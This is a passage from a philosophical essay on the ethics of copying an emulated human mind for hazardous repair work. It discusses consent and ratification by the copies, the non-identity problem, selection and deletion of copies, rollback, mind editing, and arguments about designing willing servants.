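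Besides the risks, Ines should find out how fast the copies will run, who will hold their checkpoints, who can pause or delete them, and what will happen to them when the repair work ends. She should also ask whether the company intends to copy the trained workers again, since most of the profit comes from copying the best of them many times. Her agreement to four copies could not cover four hundred, so the company would have to ask the trained copy herself for consent to make more.

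*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) raises similar questions about AI duplicates of real people, such as Holocaust survivors who have given testimony. It discusses whether someone can revoke consent to a duplicate, and whether a duplicate might be something nobody can truly consent to, just as nobody can truly consent to be a slave. Ines can change her mind until the fork. After that, she could undo her decision only by stopping four people, so the right to withdraw must then belong to each copy. And if she can't sell herself into slavery, she can't sign a promise that her copies will never leave.

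### Consent on the copy's behalf

Somebody other than Ines could consent for the copy. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and writer on digital minds, defends this idea in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She discusses *mindclones*, conscious software versions of particular people. Nobody can consent to being born, she argues, but parents can agree to experimental treatment for a newborn baby as long as they put the baby's interests before the experiment's success. An ethics committee, or a guardian such as a lawyer, could do the same for a mindclone and attach conditions. Rothblatt suggests that the committee at first allow only part of the mind to become conscious, briefly, and allow more if this causes no pain or fear. If the instruments showed a serious problem, the operators would put the mindclone into a sleep mode.

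The comparison with a baby is only partly right. A sick baby already exists and has needs, so her parents can compare treating her with leaving her untreated. No copy of Ines exists before the fork, so a committee acting in the copy's interests would instead have to judge whether her life would be good enough to begin. The comparison is even weaker after the fork. Parents decide for a baby because she can't decide for herself, but the copy is an articulate adult within moments of waking, and from then on nobody should consent for her.

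A committee with no stake in the repair work could still help. Before the fork, it could read the contract and refuse permission if the terms were bad. After the fork, it could provide the independent person who asks the copy what she wants, and make sure the company accepts her answer.

Rothblatt's essay also proposes that if a mindclone and the original are the same person, the original's request is enough, just as people may authorise plastic surgery on their own faces. This argument works only on some views of identity, and Ines can't be sure that any of them is correct. Even on Cerullo's view, where her consciousness continues in every branch, the branches soon become different selves. Unlike the surgery patient, a copy of Ines would then be living with a decision that someone else had made.

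Ines may be under pressure too. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends excluding people too close to the research when choosing the first person to emulate, because they might feel obliged to take part. If the company that wants the copies also owns the hardware Ines runs on, she has a much stronger reason to feel obliged. A committee would have to check that she could refuse without losing her job or her running time.

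### People who agree too easily

Even when nobody is under pressure, a company that needs consent will get it most easily from people who ask the fewest questions. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She might agree to a copy if she thought it would find life worth living on the wages it could earn, even while repaying a loan for its hardware. Perhaps most emulations would reject this reasoning, but the few who accepted it would keep making copies until wages had fallen to the lowest level any of them would tolerate. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman.

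Hanson expects attitudes to death to change in the same way. Some jobs might pay well if they succeed, but the copy would probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make a copy for such a job. Others would think that ending not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and he expects these people to become more common because they would take the work.

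Suppose a company asks 1,000 engineers for permission to copy them. 990 insist on guarantees that the company won't give, and the other ten will sign whatever it offers. The company can still get 1,000 workers by making a hundred copies of each of those ten, and it will have a signed consent form from every engineer it copied. The 990 protected themselves by refusing, but their refusal didn't improve the job for the copies who do it.

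The ten may have different reasons for signing. Some see their copies as strangers and don't care what happens to them. Each copy is just as selfish but cares about her own life, so she will object as soon as she learns her role. Asking the copies would therefore expose the signers' indifference. Other people sign because they would accept a hard job and an early end for themselves. Their copies will agree too, so asking them adds no protection.

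Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of giving informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. The same principle would cover an emulated person. Unless the copy is the same person as Ines, the copy herself must consent, since she is the one who does the work. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that informed consent does not reliably protect even a mind as capable as a human adult. In one of their examples, employers want unusually compliant workers, so one such individual makes so many copies of itself that they form an enormous exploited underclass. The other example is *engineered consent*, in which someone shapes a mind so that it will agree.

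Consent is therefore necessary on their view, but it isn't enough. If a worker would agree to almost anything, she has to be protected by limits on the job that apply no matter who signs, such as minimum pay, maximum hours and a guaranteed retirement. Bostrom and Shulman add that makers should avoid creating a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. A committee could apply the same standard to Ines's contract and refuse a bad job that she and all four copies would accept.

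### Asking the copy herself

*Ratification* is the copy's own agreement to her role, given after the split and with a real option to refuse. The company should ask for it as soon as she understands where she is, before any training begins. At that point she still has the values and memories of the Ines who signed, and almost the only relevant thing she has learned since is that she is the one assigned to the seabed job.

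A yes at this stage is weak evidence that the job is good for her. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible later revival, one respondent noted that an emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would have to keep expressing that enthusiasm to be faithful. If Ines was keen on the project, her copy's enthusiasm is mainly evidence that the copying worked.

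A no is more informative because it suggests that Ines was not ready to take the role when she approved it, even if she believed she was. Since the other copies started from the same state, the company should stop and ask them again, including any who have already agreed. It should also tell the original, who may be considering further copies.

The company should ask the copy again after a few subjective weeks, when she has tried the new body. Her later answers will be better informed but harder to interpret, because the training may have changed what she wants.

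Hanson mentions an arrangement in which an emulation agrees to the storage of a checkpoint, and someone can later start it and offer the new role to the person who wakes up. The offer goes to the right person, but if she turns it down, she may get retirement or be ended, depending on what the earlier emulation agreed to. If she would be ended, she is in the same position as the copy in the hotel room.

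If Ines consents in advance, the company may make the copies and offer them the job. Once a copy ratifies that consent, the company may begin to train her, as long as she remains free to stop. These rules would prevent anyone from starting the work against her will and give the company a reason to offer terms that a person would still accept after learning that she is the one who will do the job.

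The copy can't have a say in whether she exists. Even if she refuses the job, she will have woken up in a world where another woman has her home, her work and her friends, and no option the company offers her will change that. Her later approval can't settle whether it was right to start her, so Ines and the committee have to judge beforehand whether her life is likely to be good.

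## Judging whether the copy's life would be good enough to begin

Starting a copy resembles having a child in that someone decides, for a person who doesn't exist yet, that her life is worth beginning. Philosophers have long argued about when such a decision wrongs the new person, mostly with children in mind. Much of the argument also applies to a copy of Ines if the copy is a new person.

### Whether a copy could complain about being made

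Suppose a copy finds the seabed job dull and lonely, though on balance her life is worth living. She complains that the company should have given her something better. The company replies that it made her only because it needed repair workers. She wouldn't exist without the job, the company argues, so the job can't have left her worse off.

This reply relies on the *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to the combination of two ideas that seem harmless separately. One is that "what is bad must be bad for someone", as Parfit put it. The other is that almost any change before a person's conception would have led to somebody else being born. Parfit gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg, with a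 better start in life. The child she has could not have had that start. If its life is worth living, her decision seems to have been bad for nobody, yet most people think she should have waited.

The company can't use this excuse as freely as the girl can. An operator can load the same record onto the same machine and give whoever wakes up a safer job, better pay or no job at all. The company can therefore say that it would not have made this copy on better terms, but not that it could not have. The philosopher M. A. Roberts makes a similar point about ordinary births. Parents who turned down a bad bargain might still have conceived the same child, but only by an enormous coincidence, whereas an operator could make the same copy on better terms every time.

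The non-identity problem applies in full only to the loss of Ines's home, job and friends, which no offer from the company could prevent.

### The slave child

Gregory Kavka's best-known case suggests that creating someone can be wrong even if her life is worth living. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and give it at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. The child suffers but still has a life worth living. Kavka calls what the couple did "outrageous", even though without the contract they would very probably have had a different child or none.

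David Boonin denies that such choices are wrong. He thinks people condemn the couple because a low quality of life nearly always means that somebody has made a person worse off, and they forget that this case is an exception. But many philosophers have kept the exception in mind for forty years and still think the couple acted wrongly.

One explanation is that the couple violated the child's right not to be a slave. James Woodward argues that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. An airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. Parfit objects that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. Another difficulty is that few people would blame an enslaved couple with no hope of escape for having a child, though this would violate the same right.

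Exploitation better explains the difference between the two couples. The couple with the contract profited by treating their child unfairly, while the enslaved couple gained nothing from their child's slavery. The company resembles the couple with the contract because it would profit from the copy's work and it chooses her terms. If it gives her bad terms to save money, it wrongs her even if she would rather exist than not.

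### Benefits that nobody asked for

Seana Shiffrin argues that the wrong lies in the harm itself. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a present and it hits you on the head, the blow harms you even if the gold more than makes up for it. She also distinguishes preventing a harm from providing a benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of a burning car, because leaving him there would be worse, but nobody may break his arm just to make him rich.

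A person who doesn't exist yet is in no danger, so creating her can't be a rescue. On Shiffrin's view, the company would impose the hard parts of the copy's life on her for benefits she never asked for. Ratification answers much of this objection to the training, because the copy can refuse to be trained, but she can't refuse to wake up. The argument also applies to parents, since every child will suffer and die, but Shiffrin doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong. She treats procreation as morally risky and thinks that people who create someone may owe that person compensation for the burdens of life. For the company, that would mean paying for the copy's support whether or not she works.

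David Benatar does go that far. He argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone with a wonderful life. He starts from four claims:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. A lack of pain is good, even if nobody exists to benefit from it.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out on it.

An empty machine is better than a happy copy in one way, because it involves no pain. It isn't worse for lacking the copy's pleasure, because nobody is there to miss it. Benatar concludes that it is better never to start the copy. He defends the four claims by pointing to what they explain, such as why people have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable but no duty to have one who would be happy.

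Most critics attack Benatar's four claims. Ben Bradley argues that if pleasure is better than something indifferent, and its absence is indifferent, then having the pleasure must be better than not having it. *Benatar and Beyond* (Draper 2023) instead accepts all four claims but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows. Draper holds that pain is bad unconditionally, but that a person's pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. The right standard for comparing the two outcomes therefore depends on which one happens. If the copy exists, her pleasure counts and far outweighs her pain, so her existing is better. If she never exists, only the pain counts, so the empty machine is better. Neither standard is better justified than the other, so Draper concludes that the outcomes can't be ranked. This argument won't persuade someone who is ready to give up the common-sense view of happy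 lives, but it shows that Benatar's four claims aren't enough to establish his conclusion.

The same method shows clearly that it would be better not to start a copy whose life would be miserable, because by either standard her pain outweighs everything else. So the company has a strong reason, for the copy's own sake, not to make a miserable copy. It has no such reason to make a happy one, so Ines would wrong nobody by turning the company down.

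### Approval and misery

Bostrom and Shulman propose two practical tests. The *approval test* requires makers to design and treat a mind so that it is likely to approve of having been created, if it can judge that. The *misery test* forbids creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

The approval test protects people whose lives are comfortable but unwelcome to them. The copy in Karnofsky's hotel room had a good bed and the promise of a good dinner, but still didn't want to be there. The test also gives the company a reason to treat a copy well after she wakes, since her opinion of her creation will depend partly on what happens to her afterward.

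Approval is a poor safeguard on its own because makers can produce it without improving the copy's life. Suppose engineers edit a copy so that she regards her constant dread as a worthy sacrifice. She sincerely says she is glad to exist, but the dread feels as bad as it did before the edit. Even without such editing, a copy who knows no other life, or who feels she owes the company her existence, may approve of a life that an outsider can see is wretched. The misery test rules out making such a copy because it depends on how her life feels as well as what she thinks of it.

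The two tests are best treated as a minimum, because some troubling minds would pass both. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about creators who give a being a cheerful desire to sacrifice itself for their benefit. Their example is Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that longs to plunge into the sun and gather data. It knows that its makers gave it this desire, approves of that, and feels ecstasy as it dissolves. Although Sun Probe is neither miserable nor resentful, they argue that making it would be wrong if the mission were trivial enough, because a being that throws its life away for so little lacks self-respect. Bradley and Saad add that its makers may also wrong it by giving it no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

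They also share a gap, because the word "likely" sets no limit on how many copies may break down. A copy with a 5% risk of breaking down is likely to be fine, so she passes. If a million such copies were made, each would pass, but about 50,000 would break down.

### One hundred copies, five breakdowns

Suppose a company makes 100 copies and, at the invented rate, five of them break down permanently. Count a good life as 1, a failed life as −*b*, and a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it as 0. The total is then 95 − 5*b*, which is zero when *b* is 19. On this simple sum, the failed lives cancel out the good ones only if each failed life is at least 19 times as bad as a good life is good.

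The threshold depends heavily on the breakdown rate. If *p* is the share of copies who break down, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 at a rate of 1%, 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%. If a company expected a rate of 5% and got 10%, the threshold would be 9 instead of 19.

Nineteen may not be a safe margin, because an emulation can suffer for a very long time. If the misery was as intense as the good years were pleasant, 190 subjective years of misery would outweigh ten good subjective years 19 times over. At a thousand times human speed, a broken copy would live through those 190 years in about ten weeks if nobody stopped her.

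The sum also depends on 95 similar lives being worth 95 times as much as one. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same conscious life *N* times is worth *N* times as much as running it once, or only about as much. He imagines emulations in sealed computers with identical surroundings, so that every run is exactly the same. Ines's copies would soon have different experiences, but they would share her memories and do the same job. If someone counted their good lives at half value because they are so alike, but counted each breakdown in full, the threshold would fall from 19 to 9.5. A discount on the breakdowns would be harder to defend, because a copy in despair is no better off when four others are in the same state.

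A deeper objection is that the sum lets the company make up for failures by creating more people. If *b* is 30, the total is 95 − 150, or −55. The company could then start another 56 copies in a safe and pleasant office job, each with a life worth 1, and bring the total to +1, but none of the five broken copies would be better off. Adding up lives this way also leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live well.

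Some philosophers therefore give extra weight to the worst off. If each failed life counted four times, the threshold would fall from 19 to 4.75. Someone who cared only about the worst-off person would reject the programme if even one copy's life was worse than nothing, however happy the others were.

Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding up lives. A copy whose mind has broken down has a very strong objection to a policy of making copies like her. The 95 healthy copies couldn't object to a policy of making no copies, because under that policy they wouldn't exist. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds that nobody owes a justification to merely possible people. The company's customers do exist and could object to paying more for repairs, but their objection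 is much weaker than that of the copy whose mind broke down.

Applied strictly, these views would also forbid having children, since some children in any large population will have terrible lives. A less extreme approach is to consider each copy's position just before training, when she has a 95% chance of coming through well and can still refuse. If she accepts the risk when she could have had a decent life without it, she has a much weaker complaint if things go badly. Her complaint is not weakened if the company never asked her or gave her no other way to live. On Rahul Kumar's contractualist view, a creator also wrongs someone by culpably failing to manage the risks she will face. A company that trained all 100 copies at once, when it could have trained one first, would have little defence against that charge.

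Companies also have less excuse than parents for taking such risks. Bradley and Saad, discussing the fictional emulation Emma, observe that parents can want a child for the child's own sake, and that raising children is part of what makes many people's lives worthwhile. A company creates a worker for what it can get out of her. It has no welfare of its own, so creating her can't improve its life the way raising a child can improve a parent's.

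### Making up for harm with pleasure

The company might offer to compensate its copies with pleasure. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, compares this to carbon offsetting, in which a traveller pays for tree planting to cancel a flight's emissions. A maker who planned to harm a conscious system would also give it at least as much pleasure, and claim to have done no wrong overall.

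Schwitzgebel thinks that having benefited someone doesn't justify harming them later, even in the simplest human cases. If he punches a colleague, he can't justify it by pointing out that he once got her a large pay rise. In his second example, giving their child eight very happy years doesn't excuse Ana and Vijay for having him painlessly killed so that they can afford a boat.

A more careful defender might say that a benefit offsets a harm only when the two are inseparable. Someone who cracks a man's ribs while restarting his heart has done nothing wrong, because there was no gentler way to save him. The company could say that the copy's existence and her hard work are inseparable in the same way. But Ana and Vijay could say that they would never have had a child without the option of killing him, and nobody would accept that as a justification. Schwitzgebel imagines an owner telling an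 AI that it must die to save $15 a month, and that this is fair because the owner made it on that condition. The owner can keep the AI running once it exists, so its death is a condition of its existence only because the owner chose that policy. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had already argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that creators probably owe extra duties to the beings they create.

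He does accept a modest version. Neighbours have little reason to complain if someone who has just done them a huge favour runs a party until 10:30 instead of 10:00. Similarly, a company that had treated a copy very well could perhaps insist on a moderately unpleasant task, such as a week of tedious paperwork, but not on one that would cause a permanent breakdown.

Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for offsetting even if it worked. Most shoppers buy cheap meat although they could pay more for meat from animals that lived well, and buyers of emulated labour might behave the same way. Bradley and Saad's more important objection is that a benefit to one individual can't offset a harm to another, just as giving a stranger a generous present doesn't repair the wrong of stealing from someone else.

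That objection counts against using the hundred-copy sum to defend the programme. The 95 good lives belong to other people, and the five copies who break down get nothing from them, even though all hundred remember the same childhood. Even if Cerullo is right that Ines's consciousness continues in every branch, a copy who is suffering can't feel another copy's pleasure. The company has to be able to justify its treatment of each copy by what it does for her, including what it offered her before the training and what it will do if she breaks down.

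### Other ways to get the repairs done

The company should first consider whether it could manage without creating anyone. It could train Ines herself. She would bear the 5% risk and would be consenting to it on her own behalf, although she would have to leave her present job. The company would get one operator instead of four, so it would need three more volunteers for the other machines.

If the company instead hired four existing emulations and trained them at the same 5% risk, the expected number of breakdowns would still be 0.2. But each of them could compare the job with the life she already had and return to that life if she disliked the work, whereas a copy would have nothing to return to except what the company provides. The company could also hire ordinary human engineers to control the machines remotely from a ship, which would avoid any risks of fitting an emulated mind to a many-armed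 body.

These options would cost more, but perhaps not as much as the company thinks. Copying Ines saves the company the trouble of finding three or four more willing engineers, but it doesn't save any training, because all four copies would go through the full two years. The large savings would come only if the company later copied a trained worker.

A tool that feels nothing would avoid the problem, because there would be nobody to harm. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that there may be less excuse for making digital minds suffer than for making humans or animals suffer in comparable cases, since it may be easier to design a digital mind that achieves important goals without suffering. They are discussing characters in entertainment, where they also accept unconscious systems that only imitate suffering, but the point applies at least as well to repair work.

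The company would need good grounds for thinking the tool felt nothing. Cutting parts out of a copy of Ines until she stopped complaining wouldn't provide them, because she might still be able to suffer after losing the ability to complain. A control system built from scratch for the machine, without a model of a human brain, would be a much safer choice. It might not cope with an unexpected fault, but if it can do the routine repairs and an existing engineer can guide it through the rest, the company has no good reason to create anyone for the job.

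## Training the copy and changing what it wants

Suppose the company has found no other way to get the repairs done, Ines has agreed to the fork, and the first copy has woken, been told her role and accepted it. The copy still doesn't know how to run a many-armed machine on the seabed. The company could teach her as it would teach anyone else. It could also use methods no employer has had before, such as training a thousand copies of her and keeping one, or editing her mind until she works faster. Her agreement to learn a new job doesn't cover all of these.

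### Teaching and practice

Retraining is the mildest method. An instructor explains the machine, and the copy practises on a simulated pump, making mistakes and trying again as often as she needs to. She can question a lesson or reject it, and the company gains an operator who understands the work. The instructor would have to be another emulation running at her speed. If a human took one minute to answer a question, a copy running at a thousand times human speed would wait nearly seventeen hours for the reply.

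If this kind of training goes well, nobody disappears, because the copy lives through the changes and remembers most of them. Her ratification covers the training as long as the company described it honestly and lets her stop. It wouldn't cover keeping her awake for days or isolating her to make her learn faster, because she agreed to lessons, and those methods would wear her down.

### Learning a body with many arms

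Human volunteers adapt to extra or artificial limbs surprisingly quickly. Botvinick and Cohen (1998), in *Rubber Hands 'Feel' Touch That Eyes See*, hid the left arm of each of ten volunteers behind a screen and put a life-sized rubber arm in view. They stroked the rubber hand and the hidden real one at the same time with two paintbrushes for ten minutes. The volunteers reported feeling the touch where they saw the brush, and tended to feel that the rubber hand was their own.

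In *Human Tails* (2013), Steptoe, Steed and Slater gave 32 people a virtual body with a long tail. Half could steer the tail with their hips, and for the other half it moved at random. The people who could steer it felt more strongly that the body was theirs and did better at the task they were given. Those who felt that the body was theirs were also more anxious when something threatened the tail. If a copy on the seabed comes to feel that the machine is her body, she may be terrified when a falling pipe crushes one of its arms, even if the engineers have not wired the arm to cause pain.

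The longest of these experiments lasted five days. In *Robotic Hand Augmentation Drives Changes in Neural Body Representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021) trained 20 people to use a robotic extra thumb, controlled by pressing with their toes. The volunteers wore it for two to six hours a day and learned to build a tower of blocks with one hand while doing sums. Brain scans showed that the activity patterns for the fingers of that hand had become less distinct from one another. When the researchers scanned some of the volunteers again a week later, the change had faded. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) later tried the thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged from 3 to 96, and 98% of them could move objects with it within a minute.

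These results suggest that the copy could start using extra arms early in her training, but they show very little about living in such a body. Someone who wore the thumb six hours a day for five days used it for 30 hours, whereas two subjective years contain about 17,500. The volunteers also kept their own bodies and could take the device off, while the machine may have no face, no voice and no equivalent of walking. The company could reduce the strangeness by giving the copy a virtual human body outside working hours. Nobody knows whether switching every day would steady her or make both bodies feel wrong, so she should try it and decide for herself.

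### Trying many copies and keeping the best

Teachers seldom know which method works best, partly because pupils differ. Copies of one person start out identical, so a company could teach each of them differently and attribute any later differences to the teaching or to luck. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes doing this with thousands or millions of copies. The experimenters test each copy's performance, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free their hardware. The economist Bryan Caplan imagines a harsher version, in which an employer makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then threatens all the other copies with pain if they perform worse than the first group.

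The gain from adding more copies shrinks quickly. If skill after training follows a bell curve, the best of four copies will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. The company would have to train 250 times as many people for roughly three times the improvement. Some of the winner's lead will come from luck on the day of the test, which her copies won't inherit.

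At the invented 5% breakdown rate, about 50 of a thousand copies would break down. If the company deleted everyone but the winner, another 949 healthy adults would die for failing to come first. Ten such generations would mean about 500 breakdowns and nearly 10,000 deletions. The deletions would only save hardware, since the company would learn just as much about teaching if it kept the others running and offered them ordinary jobs or retirement.

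Before training starts, each copy would therefore have to agree to being one of a thousand, knowing what happens to those who don't win. Shulman explains why some people might accept even deletion. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member might follow Parfit and see her own deletion as no great loss if a copy made the night before replaces her. Another might think that she will die but accept it, as a soldier does, because others will carry on her work. Shulman expects competition to favour such groups, but Ines and her copies might not want to belong to one.

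Selecting which copies to keep can also change what the workers want, even if no engineer edits their motives. If the company always keeps the copy who works hardest and complains least, and deletes the others, the tenth-generation winner may be devoted to the job. She can truthfully say that nobody forced her to like it, but her agreement is still engineered consent, because the company got it by deleting the copies who would have answered differently.

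### Starting again from a fresh state

People work better when they are rested and interested, and they can't work while asleep. Shulman suggests that an operator could save a worker in her most productive state, run a copy from that checkpoint whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when she finished. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, such as a repair, the operator could save a new checkpoint after the worker had surveyed the damage, then use copies of it for each part.

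Bradley and Saad's fictional emulation, Emma, works on a similar system. Her makers roll her back instead of letting her sleep, and they find that for much office work she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. Employers might also pick the best stage of a whole career. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, reports that Hanson expects employers to copy workers at a subjective age of around 50 and to copy successful teams whole.

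Restarting the copy once after an hour harms her about as much as forgetting that hour would. But an operator who restarted her every hour for two subjective years would run 17,520 separate hours, and she would never remember finishing a job. She couldn't make a friend, get better at the work or notice that she had grown tired of it. Every hour, she would sincerely report that she felt fresh and didn't mind carrying on. The operator also couldn't train her without saving what she learned, because each restart would erase it.

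Rollback therefore needs its own consent. The copy should agree to the most time she can lose and the maximum number of restarts, and somebody should tell her the running total each time she wakes. Without a count, her agreement in the first hour would carry over into the ten-thousandth, because the checkpoint contains her memory of agreeing.

An operator could also use rollback to obtain the consent itself. He asks the copy to accept a dangerous task, and if she refuses, he restarts her from before he asked and tries a different approach. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give him a more than 90% chance of at least one yes. The copy who finally agreed would not remember the earlier refusals. Anyone relying on her answer should be able to see a record of every attempt, and a single refusal should count as her answer until she has had time to reconsider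 and new information.

### Editing the mind directly

Direct alteration is the most invasive way to change a copy's mind. Shulman describes software changes that would mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He thinks most such experiments would leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. He adds that being able to delete the failed emulations and reuse their hardware would be essential. According to a review at Bayesian Investor, the limited tweaks that Hanson expects might at most double a copy's IQ before further changes stopped helping.

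Suppose, for illustration, that one in every fifty alterations helps and thirty leave the copy impaired. If the company tried each alteration on one copy, ten improvements would take about 500 copies, and about 300 of them would be impaired. A later buyer of the improved worker would meet only the successes. The other copies would have been just as able to suffer, and some might be too confused to ask for help.

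Some alterations would be easy to justify. If the new body made a copy constantly seasick, and engineers understood the cause, removing the sickness would be like giving her a seasickness pill. She would benefit, she could judge the result, and she could ask for the change to be undone. An alteration that makes her work faster mainly benefits the company. In either case, the company should explain the specific change and get her agreement first, because her consent to being taught does not cover experiments on her brain.

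A company would be most tempted to change what the copy wants, because a copy who loved the work would need less pay, less rest and less persuading.

### Petersen's defence of willing servants

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making people who want to serve. He accepts that an artificial person could matter as much as a human and that slavery is always wrong. But he takes slavery to require work against a person's will, and a servant designed from scratch to want its work would not meet that condition. He compares such a servant to a retriever, which people bred to enjoy fetching. The dog itself still wants to fetch, and it would be unkind to stop it.

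In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen argues using an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which can make a person with any built-in desires. Pressing the button for an ordinary person seems no worse than having a child by unusual means. The next buttons make someone who loves sculpture or mathematics, then someone who loves helping others, and finally someone who takes deep pleasure in clean laundry. Petersen finds no point in this series where pressing the button clearly becomes wrong.

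One objection is that the laundry lover lacks autonomy because somebody else chose its desires. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their first desires. Evolution might one day produce people who are born loving art, and nobody would think them less free for that. The machine could make an exact duplicate of such a person, and it would be odd if the duplicate were less free than the original. Petersen also assumes that the laundry lover can think about its desires and give them up, as Gandhi could decide not to eat. If it did give them up, he says, it would be wrong to make it keep doing laundry.

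Petersen also answers the objection that a life spent on laundry is too poor to give anyone. He says that the laundry lover may find it richer than Shakespeare, and that making the launderer deprived nobody of a better life. He concedes that choosing to make the launderer instead of a sculptor might still be wrong, because the world would have less well-being. But someone who makes both only adds a worthwhile life. If adding a less than ideal life were wrong, he argues, most people should not have children.

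Petersen admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is wrong with all this, although he doesn't trust the feeling much. He also says nobody should design a person who will predictably be miserable or who craves tasks that are dangerous for it. A seabed job that permanently damages 5% of the people who train for it might well fall outside those limits, even for a servant designed from scratch.

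### Self-respect and freedom to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree with Petersen. They discuss Sun Probe, the instrument that wants to dive into the sun, and a talking cow from Douglas Adams that wants diners to eat it. The cow is as intelligent as the diners and matters as much as they do, yet it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers for that mistake. Their self-respect policy requires makers to design any being with human moral status so that it properly appreciates its own worth.

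Schwitzgebel and Garza find Sun Probe harder to judge, because a scientific mission may be worth dying for, so they compare it with Second Probe. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with other values and eventually chooses to study the sun. By the time it dives, it is just like Sun Probe except for its memories. They think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own than Sun Probe's, because it had time to consider other lives. Their value-openness policy would give every being that can reflect on its values a long and real opportunity to change them.

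In a later draft, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that self-respecting people should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel if someone oppresses them badly enough. He thinks creating a class of delighted servants would be morally equivalent to creating a master race and a race of slaves.

Value-openness would require that Ines's copy have long breaks, friends outside the company, other kinds of work to try, and enough money to take one of them up, not just a yearly interview about job satisfaction. This would be expensive for the company, and she might come back from a six-month break preferring to design boats. But if she never has such a chance, an outsider can learn very little from the fact that she likes her job.

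### Bales's argument from autonomy

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues against making willing servants, even in good conditions, because it impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. The servants he imagines are happy, never do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. They have no wishes apart from serving.

Part of Bales's argument is that everything such a servant wants depends on what someone else wants. It vacuums because its owner wants a clean room and cooks because its owner wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She may be content, but she isn't really running her own life. Even she would have some wishes of her own, which Bales's servants lack.

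The rest of the argument is about how the servants came to have their desires. Bales borrows two examples from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. The two women now want the same things, but only Ann's wishes seem to be her own. Mele distinguishes between causing a desire and compelling it. As Bales reads him, a maker compels a desire by building it in so deeply that the person has no practical way to get rid of it. Bales prefers to say that an outside influence is illegitimate when it fails to respect the person's agency.

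Petersen and Bales therefore disagree mainly about whether a person's history affects how free they are. Petersen uses exact duplicates to argue that two people with the same minds must be equally free, and the case of Ann and Beth is meant to be a counterexample. The two examples conflict less directly than they seem to, because the dean destroyed wishes Beth already had, while Petersen's launderer never had other wishes. Somebody could accept Petersen's view of the launderer and still condemn what the dean did to Beth.

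### When the servant already wanted something else

Ines's copy is in Beth's position. She wakes with Ines's friendships, ambitions and habits, including her preferences about work. Petersen's defence of willing servitude, the best-known one, covers only servants whose makers design their desires from scratch. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires she would have rejected. So his defence doesn't apply to a copy whom the company edits after she wakes. Bales also sets aside the case of someone whose maker overwrites earlier desires, saying it raises separate issues.

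The company may wrong her even if it edits her for her own good and she is happier on the seabed than she would have been without the edit. Bales gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off, because the choice was hers. Changing what she wants to eat, so that she never notices the switch, would hardly be more respectful.

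A company could instead edit the checkpoint before starting it. The copy would then love seabed repair from the moment she woke, and the company could argue that no one with other wishes ever existed on that machine. Petersen uses the same reasoning for his launderer, who didn't exist before its desires did. Whether this argument works depends partly on who the copy is. On Parfit's, Lewis's or Cerullo's view, her life or what matters in it continues from Ines's, and the company has overwritten Ines's wishes. If the copy is a new person, the company has a better case, though it could have started the unedited record on the same hardware just as easily.

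Even then she wouldn't be much like Petersen's launderer, because she would remember years of wanting other things. She could read Ines's old letters, recall promising herself never to take a job away from her friends, and wonder why she no longer minds doing so. Engineers could prevent such questions only by deleting memories or making her less curious, and each further change would leave less of the person they had chosen for her skill and judgement. Bales's argument also applies whoever she is, because the company would have shaped her wishes to suit its business.

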